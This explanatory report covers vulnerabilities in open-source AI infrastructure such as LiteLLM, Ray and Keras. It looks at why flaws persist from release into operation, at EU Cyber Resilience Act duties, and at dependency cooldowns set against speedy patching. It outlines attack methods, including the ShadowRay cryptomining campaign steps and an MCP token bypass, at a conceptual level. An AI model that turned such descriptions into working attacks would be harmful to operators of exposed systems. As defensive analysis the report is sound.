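Few reported flaws in AI software are specific to AI. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) took 2,888 vulnerabilities in 230 open-source components from huntr, a platform for reporting flaws in AI software. Five researchers reviewed them and classed 116, or 4%, as specific to language models or their ecosystem. Most flaws that seem related to language models are conventional, such as unsafe deserialisation, faulty login checks and path traversal, in which an attacker gets a program to use a file outside the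 intended folder.

Comparing totals between libraries is risky because one mistake can produce several records. On 12 September 2024, HiddenLayer published 11 CVE numbers for MindsDB, a platform that connects databases to AI models. Six described the same error in different integrations, which ran text from a user's query as Python code. Another four described opening a malicious pickle file at different stages of using a model. Counting each error once might give three flaws instead of 11. Databases also overlap, and Dong and colleagues reduced 597 source records to 251 flaws.

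### Do frequent releases cause more vulnerabilities?

Many AI projects release new versions every week or two, and reports of flaws in them have multiplied. Lumelsky argues that developers copy code partly because projects move at "incredible speed", and Wiz attributes weaknesses in AI infrastructure to the fast introduction of new tools. Both explanations are plausible, but neither Lumelsky nor Wiz compares fast projects with slow ones.

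Some releases add flaws. SGLang 0.5.5 apparently added an unsafe module, version 1.17.5 of NVIDIA's toolkit made its older mode vulnerable again, and Keras 3.11.0 fixed one loading flaw but introduced another. But SGLang's module would have contained the same mistake if it had been published in a yearly release. Release frequency matters only if a faster schedule changes how people work, for example by leaving less time to review each change.

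Other flaws long predate the current pace of releases. The flaw in MLflow's model loader dates from version 0.0.1, and Yupeng traces NVIDIA's symbolic-link flaw to version 1.0.0 of the toolkit. In the packages that Liu and colleagues studied, half of the vulnerabilities had gone undisclosed for more than four and a half years. A rise in this year's reports may therefore reflect how hard people are looking more than the quality of this year's code.

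The number of flaws reported in a year is roughly the number of undiscovered flaws multiplied by the share that researchers find. Suppose a library has 200 undiscovered flaws and researchers report 5% of them in the first year, or 10. In the second year, better tools let them find 20% of the remaining 190, or 38. Reports have nearly quadrupled without any change to the library's code. If its maintainers also moved from monthly to weekly releases that year, the new schedule would appear to have caused the increase.

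Several other things have changed at the same time as release schedules:

- There is more code. Dong and colleagues found 124 new AI infrastructure projects from 2023, 142 from 2024 and 262 from 2025, with another 148 in the first three months of 2026.
- Popular software has more users to notice problems and is a more attractive target for researchers. TensorFlow's prominence in the survey of 854 repositories may partly reflect how widely people use it.
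- More researchers are looking, and they look unevenly. After Oligo saw the unsafe function in Llama Stack, it searched for the same function elsewhere, and three more projects received CVE numbers within a year.
- AI tools find flaws that were already there. InfraScope's discoveries date from when the researchers ran it, whatever the age of the code.
- AI tools also write code. Lumelsky warns that they tend to repeat common examples, including insecure ones, which could add flaws at any release speed.

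Frequent releases may still have an effect, but yearly totals can't reveal one. To test for one, researchers would have to date each flaw by the change that introduced it, not by its CVE number, and divide the number of flaws by the amount of code changed. They would also have to search every version equally hard, for instance by running the same tool with the same budget on each. Otherwise old versions would look worse simply because people have had longer to examine them.

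The best test of the effect of frequent releases would compare projects that switched to faster releases at known dates with similar projects that didn't. Suppose one engine changes 100,000 lines in its last year of monthly releases, and the search finds 20 flaws introduced that year. In its first year of weekly releases, it changes 200,000 lines and introduces 40 flaws. Both years have a rate of 0.2 flaws per thousand changed lines, so the extra code is enough to explain the increase.

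If the engine had introduced 80 flaws instead, the rate would have doubled to 0.4, and haste would be a plausible cause. The researchers would then check the engines that had kept their monthly schedule. If their rate had also doubled, the cause would more likely be something that affected all the engines, such as AI-written code. A rise only in the engines that switched would support the claim, though the researchers would still need to check what else had changed in those engines. Maintainers often speed up releases because they are adding features or hiring developers, and either could raise the rate by itself.

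A higher rate of new flaws wouldn't necessarily make users less safe, because frequent releases can also deliver fixes sooner. To measure the overall effect, the study would need to record both the number of flaws and how long each one stayed in the versions people were running.

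## Why flaws in development tools persist into operation

A flaw endangers running systems from the release that introduced it until operators install a fix. That period includes the time it takes to discover the flaw, release a fix, and install it. Only operators can shorten the last stage, so a flaw can persist in running systems even when developers fix it quickly.

### One flaw, from release to deadline

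CVE-2026-59822 was a flaw in the LiteLLM gateway, which can connect models to tools such as databases and code repositories through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A request to the MCP part of the gateway can carry either a LiteLLM key or a token for the outside service. If the gateway didn't recognise a token as a LiteLLM key, it treated the token as one for the outside service and let the request through. Shriki (2026) reports in *Off Guard* that a made-up one-character token was enough to open a session.

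The flaw became public in June 2026, according to the security company Corgea. MITRE's record, *CVE-2026-59822*, lists version 1.84.0 as the fix and includes a 9 July assessment in which CISA recorded no exploitation. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that CISA added the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) list on 2 September and gave federal agencies until 16 September to deal with it.

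Agencies had already had to update LiteLLM that spring because of another exploited flaw, CVE-2026-42208. LiteLLM recommended version 1.83.10 as the remedy, and the federal deadline was 11 May, according to Paganini, in *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM*. Suppose an agency met both deadlines on the last permitted day:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Open to CVE-2026-59822? |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March | The agency installs version 1.83.0 | Yes |
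| 11 May | It upgrades to 1.83.10 because of the earlier flaw | Yes |
| June | The new flaw becomes public | Yes |
| 16 September | It upgrades to 1.84.0 | No |

The agency's gateway was vulnerable for 169 days, even though the agency followed the rules. The flaw became public in June, 62 to 91 days into that period depending on the exact date, and the gateway remained vulnerable for the other 78 to 107 days. LiteLLM's stated practice is to release a fix before publishing an advisory, so the agency could probably have installed one at any time after the disclosure.

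### How long each part lasts

It is often hard to establish when a flaw was discovered, because researchers tend to keep it quiet until a fix is ready. Studies usually measure the time to public disclosure instead. Liu and colleagues did this for the 52 language-model repositories described earlier. They identified 482 Python packages that the repositories' code imports, collected 890 vulnerabilities in them, and dated each vulnerability's introduction to the first affected release.

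The median time from introduction to disclosure reported earlier, 56.2 months, is longer than the 39 months found in an older study of Python packages in general. The difference may be weak evidence about AI software, since TensorFlow, Django and Ansible account for 71% of the 890 vulnerabilities, and Django and Ansible are general tools for websites and server administration.

Fixes came much faster. Developers had released a fix before disclosure for 68.9% of the vulnerabilities. They fixed another 28% after disclosure, with a median delay of 25 days, and never fixed the remaining 3.1%.

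In deployment, maintainers of the model repositories who updated a package because of a vulnerability did so a median of 11 days after the fixed version appeared, though the slowest took 502 days. This short median excludes 43 of the 52 repositories, because their maintainers had accepted no vulnerability-related changes.

The earlier figure, that 75.8% of projects (25 of 33) had a vulnerable dependency, overstates the problem for new installations because Liu and colleagues counted a range such as "version 2 or later" as vulnerable if any version in it had a flaw, even though pip would normally install the newest one. Exact pins don't have this ambiguity, and 19.8% of them specified a vulnerable version.

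### Tools built for closed networks

Ray is an open-source framework that spreads AI work across a cluster of machines. Users send it jobs through a programming interface, and a job can be any command. For years Ray didn't check who was sending a job, so anyone who could reach the interface over the network could run code on the cluster. This behaviour is catalogued as CVE-2023-48022.

Ray's maintainers disputed that it was a vulnerability, arguing that Ray was meant only for a "strictly-controlled network environment" and that operators had to provide the security outside the cluster. The argument has some merit, because the interface is meant to run users' commands, and on a properly closed network only trusted users can send them. But the maintainers' position left operators without a fixed version to install. The dispute also kept many operators from hearing about the problem because,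 according to Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised*, it led most scanning tools not to report the flaw.

Oligo reported in March 2024 that attackers had taken over Ray servers that their owners had left open to the internet, and used them to mine cryptocurrency and steal passwords and data. Oligo named the campaign ShadowRay.

A different group was doing the same in November 2025, and may have started in September 2024. Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), in *ShadowRay 2.0*, describe how it worked:

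1. The attackers sent a small job to many Ray servers, telling each to contact an address they were watching. The servers that did so were open to attack.
2. They then used Ray's own scheduler to start their program on every machine in the cluster.
3. The program mined cryptocurrency with about 60% of the available processors, so that the owners were less likely to notice.
4. Infected machines fetched the latest version of the attackers' script from GitLab, a code-hosting site, every 15 minutes.

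GitLab removed the attackers' account on 5 November. By 10 November, the attackers were running the campaign from a GitHub repository. GitHub took it down on 17 November, and the attackers opened another the same day.

Lumelsky and Elbaz counted more than 200,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. Some were decoys set up by researchers, and only some of the rest showed signs of compromise. Still, with so many servers exposed, it is hard to argue that a warning in the documentation was enough.

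#### Ray adds a login

Four days after the last takedown, Anyscale, which develops Ray, announced token authentication. Each cluster has a secret token, and Ray rejects requests without it. Saglam (2025) acknowledged in the announcement, *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, that open-source Ray had until then enforced no authentication for its dashboard or programming interfaces.

Saglam described the feature as "opt-out", which suggests that it was on unless users disabled it. In fact it was off. Miggo's *CVE-2025-34351* describes a new vulnerability record that someone had issued for precisely this default, and Anyscale itself later called the feature "currently opt-in". Ray's documentation sets out how the default changes:

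| Ray version | Token authentication |
|---|---|
| Before 2.52.0 | Not available |
| 2.52.0 | Available, but off by default |
| 2.59 | On when a script starts a new local cluster; an operator who starts a cluster by hand without a token gets a warning, and the cluster runs unprotected |
| 2.61 | On for every cluster unless the operator turns it off |

Ray 2.61 turns on token authentication by default, about three years after the flaw got its CVE number. Operators must upgrade to get this protection, and they must copy the same token to every machine and every program that connects. They can also turn authentication off with one setting and keep working as before. The token never expires, and Ray sends it unencrypted unless the operator adds encryption.

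A closed network doesn't fully protect Ray either. Anyscale recommends the token partly because of another flaw, CVE-2025-62593, that could let a malicious web page use a developer's browser to reach a Ray service on the developer's own network. The page's code can't read the token, so Ray rejects the request even if it reaches the service.

### Default settings that nobody changes

Some weaknesses persist because they are in the operator's settings, which updates don't change. Shriki describes a scan of 3,074 LiteLLM gateways that were open to the internet in 2026. Of these, 9.6% accepted the default master key, which anyone can look up, or required no key. Corgea gives the number of such gateways as 294.

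The master key gives administrator rights. LiteLLM also used to treat every visitor as an administrator if the operator had not set up authentication. In versions before 1.82.0, administrators could submit Python code as a custom request filter, and the gateway ran it with full control of its container or machine (CVE-2026-59821). A default key therefore let anybody exploit a flaw that otherwise required administrator rights.

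Upgrading removes that way of running code, but the default key stays valid because it is set in the operator's own configuration. Shriki also found that an administrator can make the gateway forward requests to any address, including internal ones that provide cloud credentials. LiteLLM doesn't consider this a vulnerability and hasn't changed it. As with Ray, the feature is reasonable if only trusted people can use it, but nearly one in ten public gateways didn't meet that condition.

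The 9.6% applies only to gateways that strangers can reach, and most LiteLLM installations are probably on private networks. Some of the 294 may have been decoys or abandoned experiments, though an abandoned gateway can still hold working keys to a company's model accounts.

CVE-2026-59822 shows how a sensible setting can become dangerous when a check elsewhere fails. LiteLLM lets an operator make a tool available to everyone who has a key, and its documentation recommends this for resources it describes as low-risk, such as internal knowledge bases. The faulty token check gave outsiders the same access as key holders. Wiz, Shriki's company, confirmed that hundreds of public gateways were vulnerable and saw attackers try the attack on its decoy servers.

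Developers could keep default keys from persisting into operation by making the program fail to start with one. Similarly, Ray 2.61 does not start a cluster that has no token.

### Images and pins that hold old versions

A container image keeps the versions it had when somebody built it. Restarting the container, or starting a hundred copies, gives the same old software each time. Suppose a flaw turns up in a library inside an image that a company uses to serve a model. A fix reaches users only after several people or programs have each done something:

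1. The library's developers release a fixed version.
2. If the library belongs to a base image, the base image's publisher rebuilds that image.
3. The company changes any pin that names the old library or the old base image.
4. It rebuilds its own image and tests it.
5. It replaces the running containers with new ones.

The chain can stop at any step without an error message. If step 3 hasn't happened, even an automatic nightly rebuild reinstalls the vulnerable version. Pins are designed to keep the version fixed, which also protects operators from malicious releases.

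Pins in model repositories are especially likely to be old, because they record what worked when the developers published the model. Liu and colleagues give the example of StarCoder, a model for writing code, whose dependency file pinned versions of the tqdm and Transformers libraries with known vulnerabilities. Across all the repositories, 18 of the 22 entries for Transformers allowed a vulnerable version. The developers may have moved on to a newer model, but people who run the old one still follow its instructions. This may also help explain why Keras versions from 2023 still had around a million downloads each in three weeks of 2025.

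### Upgrades that break working systems

Operators often put off fixes they know about because installing them might break something. Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write in *DepRadar* that frequent upgrades are impractical in deep learning, since each may require expensive retraining or break compatibility. They cite earlier research for this and didn't measure it themselves, but their examples show why operators worry.

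On one type of AI chip, the Transformers library mishandled a missing scaling value in Flash Attention, a faster way of doing a central calculation in language models. Programs that didn't set the value themselves kept running without an error, but their results could become numerically unstable. OpenEMMA, an open-source project for self-driving cars, met these conditions, and its developers hadn't noticed. In another case, an error in the training library Megatron distorted some training runs for months before anyone detected it. These were ordinary bugs, not security flaws, but an upgrade can introduce such an error as easily as remove one, and a test that only checks whether the program still runs will miss it.

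Compatibility problems also tie old components to one another. In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested Python programs with library versions that language models had chosen. When DeepSeek-V3.2 chose the versions, 91% of programs installed and passed a compatibility check on Python 3.10, but only 34% did on Python 3.12. Many older libraries can't be installed without distutils, a component that Python 3.12 no longer includes. An operator with such libraries can't upgrade Python without upgrading them too, and may then have to change the program's own code.

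A security fix can also ship in the same release as an unrelated change. PyTorch 2.6.0, for example, fixed the bypass of the restricted loader and also turned that loader on by default, so operators whose models the loader rejected had to change their code or settings before they could adopt the fix.

Developers can avoid this by backporting, or adding the fix to older release series as well. The Keras maintainers, for example, fixed CVE-2026-12481 in both 3.12.3 and 3.15.0. For CVE-2026-42208, the LiteLLM maintainers told users of every affected version, including those still on 1.81, to move to 1.83.7 or later. A project's support policy should state which series receive fixes and for how long, because an operator who pins an unsupported series will eventually have to make a large upgrade in a hurry.

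Wang and colleagues found that small upgrades often don't remove all known flaws. For 95% of the 1,289 vulnerable library versions they examined, every version in the same major series, such as the 2.x releases, had at least one known vulnerability. Requiring no known vulnerabilities is a strict test, because a release that fixes a critical flaw still fails if it has one minor flaw. In practice, a small upgrade will often remove the most serious problem.

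### Versions that language models choose

Developers increasingly have language models write their code, and the model may also choose which library versions to use. Wang and colleagues tested ten models on 1,000 programming questions involving 267 Python libraries, all posted on Stack Overflow between 2020 and 2025. Each model answered every question twice, once giving library versions in comments beside the code and once in a separate requirements file, which lists packages for pip to install. The researchers then compared the versions with a February 2026 database of known vulnerabilities.

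When models wrote library versions in comments, 36.7% to 55.7% of the tasks included at least one version with a known vulnerability, depending on the model. Between 63% and 75% of these vulnerable versions had a flaw rated high or critical. With a requirements file, 21.8% to 44.3% of the tasks included a vulnerable version.

The models mostly chose old versions. The median version was released 9 to 31 months before the model's training data ended, and different models tended to pick the same ones. When the models specified a version of requests, a library for fetching web pages, they chose 2.31.0 three-quarters of the time. According to Wang and colleagues, this is because a version that has been popular for years appears in far more documentation and code than a recent one. Between 72% and 91% of the vulnerabilities were public before the model's training data ended, so lack of information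 wasn't the main problem.

The researchers also tried two remedies in the comments condition. They told the models to avoid versions with known vulnerabilities, and separately gave them a list showing the safest available version of each library. The table shows the percentage of tasks with a vulnerable version for five of the ten models.

| Model | Requirements file | Comments | Comments, told to avoid flaws | Comments, given safe versions |
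|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 28.1 | 46.2 | 44.0 | 10.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.8 | 50.5 | 54.8 | 15.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.6 | 50.7 | 51.9 | 15.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 35.6 | 55.7 | 54.9 | 22.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 44.3 | 36.7 | 36.8 | 23.0 |

The instruction made almost no difference, while the list cut the rate by more than half for most models. Having a tool look up secure versions therefore helps a developer much more than asking the model for them.

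The percentages in the first two columns include versions the models didn't choose, because the researchers counted the newest release when a model named no version. GPT-5.4 gave versions for only 6% of the libraries in its requirements files, so most of its 28.1% must come from newest releases that had known flaws. Django 6.0.1, the most common vulnerable version in the comments condition, was probably counted this way too, since most of the models' training data ended before it came out. The study also included only libraries with at least one recorded vulnerability, which makes the rates higher than they would be for a random set of libraries.

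The models' choices very likely added to the vulnerabilities. Qwen3-30B gave version numbers least often of any model in comments, where it had the lowest rate of vulnerable tasks, and most often in requirements files, where it had the highest. DeepSeek-V3.2 doesn't fit this pattern, because it named versions for about half the libraries in its requirements files but had a rate of only 23.2%.

The models were released between April 2025 and March 2026 and answered without access to the package index. A newer coding agent that checks the index before pinning a version may do much better. But code written without that check is already in use, and a version number in a comment can easily become a pin when someone turns a trial script into a service.

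### Whether an attacker can reach the flaw

A system can contain a vulnerable component that an attacker cannot exploit, so the figures from Wang and colleagues and from Liu and colleagues measure possible exposure rather than proven danger.

To find out whether a flaw is reachable, an operator must check whether the program uses the affected function or feature and whether an attacker can get input to it. For CVE-2026-59822, that means checking whether strangers can connect to the gateway's MCP addresses. How much they could do depends on which tools the operator has connected.

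| System | Does an audit of versions report it? | Can an outsider reach the flaw? |
|---|---|---|
| An old Keras version in a program that loads only the company's own models | Yes | No, unless the attacker can replace those models |
| LiteLLM 1.83.10 on a private network | Yes | Only after getting into the network |
| LiteLLM 1.83.10 on the internet, with tools open to every key holder | Yes | Yes |
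| An old Ray version with its job interface on the internet | Often not, because of the dispute | Yes |
| The newest LiteLLM on the internet, with the default master key | No | Yes |

The problems in the last two rows are the most worrying, because an operator who relies on audits of installed versions would see little or nothing wrong. An external scan of the company's network would find both problems.

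DepRadar, a tool by Gao and colleagues, can do part of this analysis. It uses AI agents to read a library's bug fix, work out which settings and function calls trigger the bug, and look for them in a program that uses the library. In a test on 122 programs, it found 90% of the affected ones, and 80% of its warnings were correct. That would help in deciding which of 50 updates to install first, but it isn't good enough to justify skipping a security fix, because the tool missed the other 10% and the test covered ordinary bugs that nobody was trying to trigger.

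A flaw can also become reachable without any new software. A colleague may turn on a feature, connect a tool or open a port months after the operator has dismissed the flaw as unreachable. Operators who postpone a fix because a flaw is unreachable should record the condition that makes it so, such as "no MCP tools connected", and check it again when the configuration changes.

### What the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires of suppliers

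The EU's Cyber Resilience Act makes suppliers responsible for some of these problems. It covers software and devices that companies supply commercially in the EU. Under the text adopted in October 2024, the reporting duties start on 11 September 2026 and most other duties start on 11 December 2027.

Manufacturers must supply products with secure default settings and without known exploitable vulnerabilities. A gateway that accepts a publicly known master key would have trouble meeting that standard. Manufacturers must also distribute updates securely and provide security fixes promptly and generally free of charge. Where technically feasible, they must separate security fixes from new features, which would address the problem PyTorch users had with version 2.6.0. Automatic security updates should be on by default where appropriate, but users must be able to postpone them or turn them off.

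The support period, during which a manufacturer must deal with vulnerabilities, has to reflect how long people can expect to use the product. It must last at least five years, unless the expected use is shorter. Each security update must remain available for at least ten years or for the rest of the support period, whichever is longer. A software manufacturer may fix only its newest version if users of older versions can move to it for free and without extra costs for adapting their hardware and software. That condition could matter a good deal for AI software, where a new version may need a different driver or GPU.

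A manufacturer that learns of an attack exploiting a vulnerability in its product has to send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours, both to a national computer emergency team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. Severe incidents have the same first two deadlines, but the final report is due a month after the fuller notification. These incidents include break-ins that could put malicious code into a product, so a compromised release pipeline could be reportable even if nobody had found a flaw in the software itself. The reporting duties also apply to products that were already on the market.

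Open-source software falls outside most of these rules if its developers don't supply it commercially, and people who only contribute code to someone else's project have no duties under the act. Foundations and similar organisations that give lasting support to open-source software intended for commercial use count as "stewards". They must have a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with the authorities and meet limited reporting duties, but the authorities can't fine them. A company that offers both a free and a paid edition, as LiteLLM does, probably has the full duties for at least the paid one.

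A manufacturer that builds free components into a commercial product is responsible for the whole product. It must check the components with due care, report any vulnerability it finds to their maintainers and, if it writes a fix, share the relevant code with them. A company that runs Ray or LiteLLM only for itself isn't a manufacturer, so the act doesn't require it to install the fixes that others must supply.

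## Whether to install updates at once or wait

An operator who installs every update immediately gets security fixes early, but gets malicious releases before anyone has noticed them. Waiting a few days avoids most malicious releases, but gives attackers more time to exploit flaws that an update fixes.

### How pip and uv apply a cooldown

With a three-day dependency cooldown, pip ignores every file uploaded to the index in the past three days and chooses the newest version that remains. On 24 March 2026, this would have stopped pip from installing either malicious version of LiteLLM. PyPI's index has listed each file's upload time since 2022, so installers can apply the rule without any change to the server.

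The installer uv has accepted cooldowns set as a length of time since December 2025, and pip has since version 26.1 (Nesbitt, 2026, *Package managers need to cool down*). Both tools write a three-day delay as "P3D". PyPI gives the following settings for that delay, first for uv and then for pip.

```toml
[tool.uv]
exclude-newer = "P3D"
```

```ini
[install]
uploaded-prior-to = P3D
```

Both tools also accept a fixed date. The same command then installs the same versions six months later, but it also leaves out every security fix released after that date until somebody changes it.

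A cooldown in one project's settings doesn't cover software installed outside that project, such as the editor plugin that brought the malicious LiteLLM onto the FutureSearch engineer's laptop. PyPI therefore recommends setting the cooldown for the whole machine. Even a machine-wide cooldown covers only Python packages, so a program that pulls a container image tagged "latest" or loads a model by name still gets the newest files at once.

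*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that use Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates. Only 135 had turned on Dependabot's cooldown by the end of April 2026, and most of those chose seven days. Another project had misspelled the setting, so its updates were not delayed. Dependabot has since made a three-day cooldown the default, which will probably protect far more projects than voluntary adoption did.

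### The case for waiting

The argument for a cooldown has three premises:

- People find most malicious releases within a few days.
- Other people will find them while the operator waits.
- A few days' delay costs little.

#### How quickly people find malicious releases

The malicious versions of LiteLLM, Telnyx and `agent-framework` each stayed on PyPI for less than four hours. Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) gives similar figures for two attacks on JavaScript packages: about three hours for Axios and four for s1ngularity. A one-day cooldown would have blocked all of these. The fake torchtriton package was available for about five days, so avoiding it would have required a longer cooldown.

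*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructed 12 attacks in which someone used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of existing packages. The 41 malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. Waiting one day after each release before installing it would have kept out 36 of them, and waiting seven days would have kept out 40. The removal time of the last one is unknown.

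Tassio (2026), a doctoral student at the University of Kansas, combined malware records from GitHub's advisory database with download figures for npm, the main JavaScript package index. In an October conference talk, Tassio recommended waiting until a release is at least eight days old before installing it, which he or she said would have "little to no negative impact on developers". The time taken to detect malware supports a delay of about a week, but the data can't show how much harm results from receiving security fixes a week late.

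The share of attacks that a cooldown would block depends on which attacks are counted. In an informal survey of 21 well-known incidents, daniakash.pages.dev's *Minimum Release Age is an Underrated Supply Chain Defense* found that a seven-day cooldown would probably have blocked only 11. In some of the others, attackers worked their way into a project over months or maintainers sabotaged their own software. Cooldowns work best against an attacker who steals a token and publishes immediately, as in most of the PyPI attacks described earlier.

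These studies can count only malicious releases that somebody eventually found, and finding one can take years. *CHASE* (2026) mentions a PyPI package that stole cloud credentials from March 2021 to November 2024. It was downloaded 37,100 times in those 44 months, about as many times as the malicious LiteLLM versions were in 48 minutes. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020) records a malicious npm package that went undetected for 1,216 days after an attacker took over an abandoned project. Popular packages have more people watching them, so a cooldown is probably less reliable for obscure ones.

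Datadog warns that attackers may adapt by writing malware that stays inactive until a typical cooldown has passed. Users would then see no symptoms during the wait, so someone would have to read the code to find the malware in time.

#### Who finds them

In March 2026, PyPI apparently first heard about the malicious LiteLLM versions from the engineer whose laptop had crashed. If everyone had been using a cooldown, that laptop would not have installed the malware and crashed, so the engineer would not have reported it.

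Paterson (2026), in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, argues that people who wait to install updates rely on others to act as "unpaid, inadvertent beta testers" and benefit only because somebody else gets hacked first. Paterson considers this unfair, and unsustainable if everybody does it.

William Woodruff, an early advocate of cooldowns, replied that people who wait rely mainly on security companies, which have a financial incentive to find malware quickly (Brockmeier, 2026, *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up*). These companies can download new files from the index and inspect them without waiting for anybody to run them. Woodruff also expects that some people will always want the newest version.

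There is good evidence that scanning on this scale is practical. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) tested an automatic detector on 91,949 PyPI packages over 37 days. Each day, the detector found an average of 2.48 malicious packages and raised only about two false alarms. But this count doesn't show how many malicious packages it missed.

The March attack gives some support to both sides. The engineer reported the malware in LiteLLM before any scanning company did, so users were better at detecting it, at least in the first 79 minutes. But a three-day cooldown would have given scanners more time to find the same malware, and they would very likely have detected it from its unusually large `.pth` file.

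Paterson would prefer an upload queue, in which the index holds every new release for a few days before making it public. Scanners would have time to check the release, nobody would need to configure anything, and the index could notify a project's maintainers that a release was waiting. LiteLLM's developers would then have learned in March about a release none of them had made. Woodruff agreed that queues would be better, but thought it would be hard to take instant publishing away from developers who are used to it. A queue would also need a way to let urgent fixes through.

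#### What a delay costs

Waiting a week to install a release that only adds features usually does little harm and can help. Tanaka and colleagues cite earlier research showing that developers often have to go back to an older version after a faulty release, which they could have avoided by waiting for others to find the fault. Waiting is much more harmful when the release fixes a flaw that attackers can reach.

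### The case for speed

Publishing a fix also reveals the flaw, because anyone can compare the new code with the old. Finding the flaw this way used to take skill and time, which gave users a chance to update first. In October, LiteLLM (2026) wrote that anyone can now have an AI model read each new release and identify the flaws it fixes. The company assumes that attacks begin when it publishes a release, even if it hasn't yet published an advisory.

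Attackers exploited several flaws in AI software within two days of disclosure in 2026:

- LMDeploy, a toolkit for serving language models, in less than 13 hours, according to The Hacker News (2026).
- Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, in about 20 hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Hackers Exploit Critical Langflow Bug in Just 20 Hours*.
- LiteLLM (CVE-2026-42208) within 36 hours, according to SC Media's *LiteLLM exploited within 36 hours of disclosure via SQL injection bug*.

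A seven-day cooldown that also applied to security fixes would have left users of all three exposed for most of a week while attacks were under way. But these cases made the news because the attacks came so quickly, so they don't show what usually happens.

The security company VulnCheck keeps its own list of exploited vulnerabilities. Garrity (2026) analysed the 495 vulnerabilities added to the list in the first half of 2026 in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*. The table combines some categories from the full report, *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (VulnCheck, 2026).

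| Time from publication to first evidence of exploitation | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited on or before the day of publication | 116 | 23.4% |
| 1–31 days | 75 | 15.2% |
| 32–365 days | 156 | 31.5% |
| More than a year | 148 | 29.9% |

For the flaws in the top row, even an operator who updated on the day of publication may have been too late. In more than 60% of cases, the first evidence appeared over a month after publication, so an operator who waited a week to update would have been in time. The list includes 28 flaws in AI systems such as LiteLLM, Ollama, MLflow and Ray, but VulnCheck doesn't give exact timings for these flaws.

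Exploitation seems to be getting faster. VulnCheck's median time to exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Infosecurity Magazine cites a project called Zero Day Clock, whose median had fallen to hours by 2024. The two medians probably measure different things. VulnCheck's includes old flaws that attackers had only just begun to exploit, which makes it longer.

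Attackers still exploit only a small share of flaws. Garrity found 495 newly exploited flaws in six months, equal to 1.4% of the roughly 35,000 flaws published in that period and down from a peak of 2.7% in the second half of 2023. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, or about 0.6% of the number published.

These percentages are a good reason not to treat every fix as an emergency, but they don't justify delaying a fix for a serious flaw in a public gateway. The average includes thousands of flaws in software that few people use or that attackers can't easily reach. A gateway that holds keys to several model providers is a much more attractive target. CISA's June directive gives federal agencies as little as three days to deal with the most urgent flaws, so a three-day cooldown could use up all of that time.

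### A model of the trade-off

A simple model shows why the best delay depends on what a release contains. Let *d* be the delay in days. The expected harm is

*H*(*d*) = *p* × *s*(*d*) × *M* + *q* × *d* × *F*,

where:

- *p* is the chance that a release is malicious.
- *s*(*d*) is the share of malicious releases that nobody has found after *d* days.
- *M* is the loss from installing a malicious release.
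- *q* is the daily chance that an attacker exploits a flaw the release would have fixed.
- *F* is the loss if that happens.

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose one release in 10,000 is malicious, and an attack costs $1 million whether it comes through a malicious release or an unpatched flaw. The share of malicious releases still undiscovered is 100% at first, 12% after one day, 5% after three, 2% after seven and 1% after fourteen. The daily chance of exploitation is 1 in 2 million for the flaws a routine release fixes, and 1 in 2,000 for a serious flaw in a public gateway.

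| Delay | Harm from malicious release | Harm from unfixed flaw (routine release) | Total (routine release) | Harm from unfixed flaw (security fix) | Total (security fix) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | $0 | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| 1 day | $12 | $0.50 | $12.50 | $500 | $512 |
| 3 days | $5 | $1.50 | $6.50 | $1,500 | $1,505 |
| 7 days | $2 | $3.50 | $5.50 | $3,500 | $3,502 |
| 14 days | $1 | $7 | $8 | $7,000 | $7,001 |

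Of these delays, seven days is best for the routine release, and no delay is best for the security fix. Waiting one day reduces the expected harm from a malicious release by $88. It is therefore worthwhile only if the unfixed flaw adds less than $88 of expected harm a day, or a daily chance of exploitation below about 1 in 11,000. An operator whose gateway is on a private network might reasonably judge the risk to be lower than that.

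An operator can sometimes reduce *q* without installing anything. For CVE-2026-42208, LiteLLM's maintainers gave users who couldn't upgrade immediately a setting to change in the meantime, as SC Media reported. Disconnecting an exposed gateway from the internet for a day has a similar effect.

The model doesn't account for the jump in a flaw's daily risk that can occur when somebody publishes a working attack, or for the effect of other people's behavior on the speed of discovery. As more people adopt cooldowns, *s*(*d*) will fall more slowly if users find most malicious releases by running them, but it will hardly change if scanners find most of them.

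### Exceptions for security fixes

One policy is to delay routine releases but install security fixes at once. Dependabot and Renovate, another update tool, do this by default. However, an attacker who can make a malicious release look like a security fix can bypass the delay.

In the model, suppose attackers do this so often that one supposed security fix in 1,000 is malicious, instead of one in 10,000. Installing at once then has an expected harm of $1,000. Waiting a day has an expected harm of $620, with $120 from malicious releases and $500 from the unfixed flaw. Attackers would be using the exception often enough to make immediate installation the worse choice.

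The risk of an attacker abusing the exception depends on who decides that a release is a security fix. Anyone with a stolen publishing token can write "urgent security fix" in the release notes, so a tool shouldn't rely on the notes. A record in a vulnerability database is better evidence. In the comments on Brockmeier's article, one reader objected that anybody can get a CVE number. Another replied that an attacker might not want to draw that much attention to a malicious release. Both points are fair, but an attacker who needs only a few hours might accept the attention.

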